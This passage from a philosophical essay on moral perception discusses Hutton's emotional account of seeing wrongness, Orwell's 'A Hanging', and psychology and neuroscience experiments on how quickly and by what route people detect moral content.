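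This works well for M, whose jealousy was a sign she could recognize. It works less well for Katherine if everyone she knows shares her hostility. She isn't tired or jealous, her outrage is the same every time, and nobody tells her it is misplaced. So the method can remove errors caused by passing moods, but it may not remove errors caused by a bad upbringing, which are the ones that most worry critics of moral observation.

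### Orwell and the puddle

Emotions might also affect what we see. George Orwell's essay "A Hanging" (1931) describes a condemned man who steps aside on his way to the gallows to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that he then saw for the first time the "unspeakable wrongness" of cutting short a healthy life. Hutton suggests that Orwell felt guilty and that the guilt altered his visual experience so that the hanging looked wrong to him.

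Hutton shows that a person's other mental states can affect perception in this way by describing a recording that sounds like meaningless whistles at first. After listeners hear an ordinary recording of the same sentence, they can hear the words in the whistles. The usual theory of moral perception is that moral *beliefs* have a similar effect on what we see. But if Orwell already believed that hanging was wrong, he had nothing to realize when the prisoner avoided the puddle, and if he didn't believe it, the belief can't explain what he saw. Hutton's proposal avoids this dilemma because a person can feel guilty about something he believes is permissible.

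Hutton presents the proposal as a hypothesis that is less simple than his view that moral experiences are just emotions. He finds the evidence that emotions affect perception promising, but he doesn't claim that scientists have established the proposal.

Another objection to the proposal, from Robert Cowan, is that if Orwell's guilt already gives him reason to believe that the hanging is wrong, a visual experience of wrongness adds nothing. Hutton replies that a state can need justification without being able to justify a moral belief. Philosophers who think that guilt is a response to an act and doesn't represent the act as wrong could say that Orwell gets a reason to believe that the hanging is wrong only when guilt changes how it looks to him. This answer is coherent, but it isn't available to those who accept Hutton's other view, that emotions justify moral beliefs directly. On that view,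 Cowan's objection seems right, and Orwell could have learned just as much if guilt hadn't changed how the hanging looked.

Of the accounts that don't require wrongness to be visible, the emotional one deals best with the charge that moral observation only returns what the observer already believed, because emotions so often conflict with beliefs. It also explains how people can recognize very different acts as wrong without any common look, since indignation can be a response to fraud as well as to violence. Nor does wrongness have to act on the senses, as long as information about the act reaches us. (If Orwell's guilt did change how the hanging looked, then wrongness would have a kind of look after all, but one that came from him.)

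The account does not answer Harman's charge that we can explain moral judgments without moral facts. When he said that the onlooker's judgment might only reflect her moral sensibility, he could easily have meant her tendency to feel horror at cruelty. Hutton can say that in a well-brought-up person the features that cause the horror are the ones that make the act wrong. But Katherine's upbringing gave her the same kind of tendency, and we can explain either woman's judgment by mentioning only what she saw and how she learned to feel about it.

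## What have experiments found about seeing moral qualities?

In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton says that philosophers who believe visual experience can present an act as wrong have found no experimental evidence for this. Psychologists have found evidence for two weaker claims, that attention favors morally relevant things and that people can make moral judgments very quickly. Either could be true even if nobody's visual experience ever presented an act as wrong.

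### Words at the edge of awareness

The most disputed experiments use words instead of scenes. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each string was a word. The morally relevant words, such as "kill" and "should", were about as long and as common in English as the other words, such as "die" and "could". Participants recognized the moral words more often when a flash lasted roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds, near the limit of what people can consciously see. With shorter flashes they could see too little of either kind, and with longer ones they could read nearly everything. The researchers pooled three experiments and found that differences in how emotionally arousing, extreme or pleasant the words were did not explain the result.

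The effect is small. In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), Gantman and Van Bavel repeated the test with 79 students. Each word flashed for 40 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands to cut off any lingering image. The students correctly identified 63 percent of the moral words and 58 percent of the non-moral words, when guessing would have been right about half the time.

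Even a large effect would not show that people see wrongness, because the word "kill" on a screen isn't wrong. At most, the experiments support the claim that people attend more readily to morally relevant things, and Vance and Werner use them to support that claim.

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, argued that the effect has nothing to do with morality. The moral words, such as "illegal", "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, while the non-moral words, such as "limited", "steel" and "tired", were not. If people recognized the moral words more often only because reading a word brings related words to mind, as Toribio also suggests, any group of related words should produce the effect. Firestone and Scholl first repeated the original finding with a longer list of moral words. They then replaced the moral words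 with words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and people recognized these more often than unrelated words too. The same happened with words about transportation, such as "car" and "passenger".

Gantman and Van Bavel replied that the comparison was weak because Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned people to the moral, clothing and transportation experiments. They added that similar results can have different causes. "Kill" and "just" both concern morality, but they have much less in common than "pilot" and "airport", so one may not bring the other to mind as easily. Even if memory contributes to the effect, the importance of morality to people could also contribute.

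These criticisms are fair, and they show that memory may not be the whole explanation. But because of the clothing experiment, anyone who cites the original finding as evidence about vision now has to show that memory doesn't explain all of it.

The 2016 paper offers some evidence that motives matter as well. Before the word task, each student looked for a minute at a poster of eleven wanted murderers. The word "arrested" covered eight of the faces on some students' posters and two on others. Students who saw the poster with eight arrests were less likely to recognize moral words afterward. In a second experiment, people who read that an attacker had been arrested were also less likely to recognize moral words than people who read that he had escaped punishment.

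Simple priming by related words would not predict this, since the students who saw "arrested" eight times should have had crime and justice more in mind. The researchers analyzed the results from the first 39 students before adding 40 more, which makes a chance result more likely, although the second experiment points the same way. A more basic problem is that unfinished business tends to stay on people's minds. Someone still bothered by the murderers at large may find words like "guilty" easier to retrieve, which would again be an effect on memory.

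Recordings of brain activity haven't settled whether attention or memory explains the effect. *The time-course of moral perception* (Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues, 2020) found the effect again while measuring electrical activity at the scalp. According to *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, moral words in that study produced a larger late response, even after allowing for how emotional the words were. Researchers usually interpret this kind of response as a sign of increased attention, but a late response also fits the memory explanation.

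### A collision that only seems to happen

Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez (2018) used moving pictures instead of words. They relied on people seeming to see causes, as in Siegel's example of the two silhouettes. They showed people a car accident in which a person was injured but it was unclear whether one car had hit another. Changing the timing of irrelevant events elsewhere in the display made the collision look more or less like a cause, and people's moral judgments changed too. The effect went away when the researchers interfered with how people processed the motion.

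This is good evidence that what people see can alter their moral verdicts without their noticing. But vision gave the viewers only a non-moral claim, that one car made the other move, and they needed something more to get from that claim to blame. The experiment also shows one way science can correct a moral judgment. If we know that the first car never touched the second, we know that anyone who blamed its driver for hitting it was misled.

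What comes between the motion and the blame is a matter of dispute. According to Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, in *Moral Dynamics*, De Freitas and Alvarez are among several researchers who have proposed a direct route from visible features to moral judgments. On one such theory, the farther someone travels to hurt a victim, the worse people think of him. Sosa and colleagues think that viewers first work out what the agent wants. They assume that people act to get the most reward at the least cost:

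U = R − C

Here U is how well the agent does overall, R is the reward it expects from the outcome, and C is the action's cost to the agent, which the researchers measure as physical effort. An agent that makes a great effort to harm someone must want the harm strongly, or the action wouldn't be worth the effort. So the model predicts that blame will increase with the total effort an agent spends on causing the harm.

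Distance and effort usually go together, but an agent that first runs around in circles for no reason travels farther without putting any more effort into the harm, and the model doesn't count the circles. The researchers tested the model with animations in which an agent could push a victim into a fireball, or the fireball into the victim, who couldn't see it. In the published version, Sosa and colleagues (2021) report three experiments and add that people also consider what part the action played in causing the outcome.

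If Sosa and colleagues are right, people who see the motion form a belief about the agent's desires, and that belief leads them to blame the agent. They expect this process to be fast and automatic, so their disagreement with the direct theories isn't about speed.

### Deliberate blows and accidents

Decety and Cacioppo (2012), in *The speed of morality*, studied how soon the brain distinguishes intentional from accidental harm. They recorded electrical activity in the brains of adults watching short videos of both, including one in which a golf club accidentally hits someone. UChicago News' *Moral evaluations of harm are instant and emotional, brain study shows* reports that activity in a region toward the back of the right side of the brain differed between the two kinds of video within about 60 milliseconds. A region at the front of the brain that is important for moral decisions responded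 at about 180 milliseconds.

Decety took the results to show that working out intentions is "the first step in moral computations". If so, the earliest signal concerns a non-moral fact about a man's mind, namely whether he meant to swing the club at someone. The finding therefore supports the claim that moral judgment can begin very early, not that wrongness appears in experience. Sixty milliseconds is about how long signals from the eye take to reach the first visual areas of the brain, so it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out an intention by then, unless the videos of deliberate blows already looked different, for instance in how the attacker stood. In its account, the university also calls the brain "hard-wired" to recognize intentional harm, but a study of adults can't show this, because adults have had decades to learn what an attack looks like.

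For *Early detection of intentional harm in the human amygdala*, Hesse, Sigman, Bekinschtein and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of a few patients, which is rarely possible. They found that the amygdala, a structure important for emotion, responded to intentional harm in less than 200 milliseconds. This fits the view that feelings enter into moral judgment early, which Hutton would welcome.

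Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, tried to remove two weaknesses of earlier timing studies. In those studies, people had usually been attending to the pictures, and the moral and immoral pictures might have differed in simple visual ways. Sun and colleagues used a brain response to breaks in a pattern, which appears even when a person is busy with another task. They showed 20 students pictures of caring and harmful acts for 300 milliseconds each. In some blocks the harmful pictures were common and the caring ones rare, and in others it was the reverse, so the researchers could compare the brain's response to the same pictures when they were surprising and when they were not. In one phase the students ignored the pictures and watched a small cross for changes, and in the other they looked out for a house or a forest.

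Rare harmful pictures produced an early response, which was no weaker when the students were busy with the cross. Rare caring pictures produced only a later one. Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain detects immoral content automatically. Their control is good because it compares each set of pictures with itself. However, harmful pictures may share visible features, such as raised fists, and a change in those features could have caused the early response. The cross was also in the middle of the pictures, so the students could hardly avoid looking at them.

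Another difficulty is that the brain may have registered the harm in the pictures rather than their immorality. In ratings made beforehand on a scale from 1 to 9, the immoral pictures averaged 7.03 for harm and the moral ones 1.41. The researchers restricted the pictures to harm and care to avoid mixing different kinds of moral concern, but as a result the experiment can't separate a response to harm from a response to immorality.

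### Who did what to whom

De Freitas and Hafri (2024), in *Moral Thin-Slicing*, gave people less than a tenth of a second to look at each photograph of two people interacting. The viewers could reliably pick out the scenes that showed a moral transgression. De Freitas and Hafri explain this by saying that people quickly and separately extract who acted on whom and how harmful the act was, which moral judgments usually depend on. In a draft that Ethical Psychology (2023) quotes, they suggest that vision helps produce rapid moral judgments in typical cases and saves people from having to deliberate.

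Earlier work supports the part about roles. *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes is Rapid* reports two experiments in which people saw a series of scenes of a man and a woman interacting, and had to identify a character's gender as fast as they could. The task didn't depend on who was acting on whom, but people were slower when the character they were looking for switched between acting and being acted on from one scene to the next. They seem to have noticed the roles without trying to.

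It is less clear that they noticed them by *sight*. Petrov and Du (2024), in *Are Abstract Relational Roles Encoded Visually?*, still described this as controversial. Knowlton, Schwitzgebel and Hafri (2026), in *To act or be acted upon*, report that doers attract attention in some visual tasks, and *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* found a similar preference among Basque and Spanish speakers who saw pictures for 300 milliseconds. But people also look first at the doer when nobody is doing anything wrong, so the preference is weak evidence that attention is drawn to what matters morally, especially since the victim's distress often matters most.

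Brain scans raise a similar problem. Lauer (2025), in *MoralNet*, could tell from activity in people's visual cortex which of several categories of moral intuition a picture belonged to. That activity may reflect the objects in the pictures rather than their moral qualities. A computer model that used the objects predicted the categories much better than models that used only simple visual features, and Lauer suggests that object identity may be important. If pictures of violence tend to contain guns, a brain area that responds to guns will also distinguish pictures of violence, whether or not it responds to anything moral.

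### Why speed does not settle the question

If people can judge that a scene is morally wrong after seeing it for a tenth of a second, the judgment itself may still have taken longer, because they can go on thinking after the picture has gone. Even an instant judgment need not be a perception. Anyone who glances at "2 + 2" thinks of four at once, although there is no four on the page. Norma's reaction to the burning cat could be just as quick if it were the habitual transition in thought that Väyrynen describes.

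Perception can also be slow. Some pictures contain a hidden three-dimensional shape that people see only after staring for a minute. So we can't distinguish perception from inference by how long each takes.

*The Language of Vision* describes a better test, which researchers have used for causation. People repeatedly watched one disc strike another to the left and right of the point where they were looking. Afterward, ambiguous collisions in those places looked less causal to them, much as a gray patch looks greenish after you have stared at red. Collisions above and below that point looked the same as before. When people moved their eyes, the affected places moved too. If they had only been inferring that one disc moved the other, repeated viewing should have affected their judgments everywhere. Because the effect was tied to a part of the retina, it suggests that the visual system itself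 was responding to causes.

The same test for morality might show people many cruel shoves on the left of a screen, then ask whether an ambiguous shove looked less cruel on the left than on the right. Hutton says that philosophers cite this kind of adaptation as evidence for other sorts of rich perceptual content, but that nobody has comparable evidence for moral content. A positive result would make Väyrynen's explanation much harder to defend, but researchers would still need to show that people had adapted to cruelty and not to force or the look of pain.

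### How the experimenters chose their examples

Better equipment can't solve that last problem. Because moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, a wrong act and a permissible one always differ in some non-moral way, and a person's eyes or brain could be responding to that difference. A response to very different kinds of wrong acts, but not to innocent ones, would be stronger evidence of seeing wrongness than a response to harm alone. But someone would first have to sort the acts into wrong and innocent, as with the witness whose record we wanted to check.

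The existing experiments relied on ordinary people to sort the words and pictures. Gantman and Van Bavel asked students to rate how relevant each word was to morality, and Sun and colleagues asked 30 people to rate their pictures. This is a sensible way to find out how people respond to what *they* consider immoral, but it can't show that their moral judgments are right. If the raters and participants had all been prejudiced against interracial marriage, their brains might have responded to photographs of interracial couples as early and as automatically as the students' brains responded to pictures of harm.
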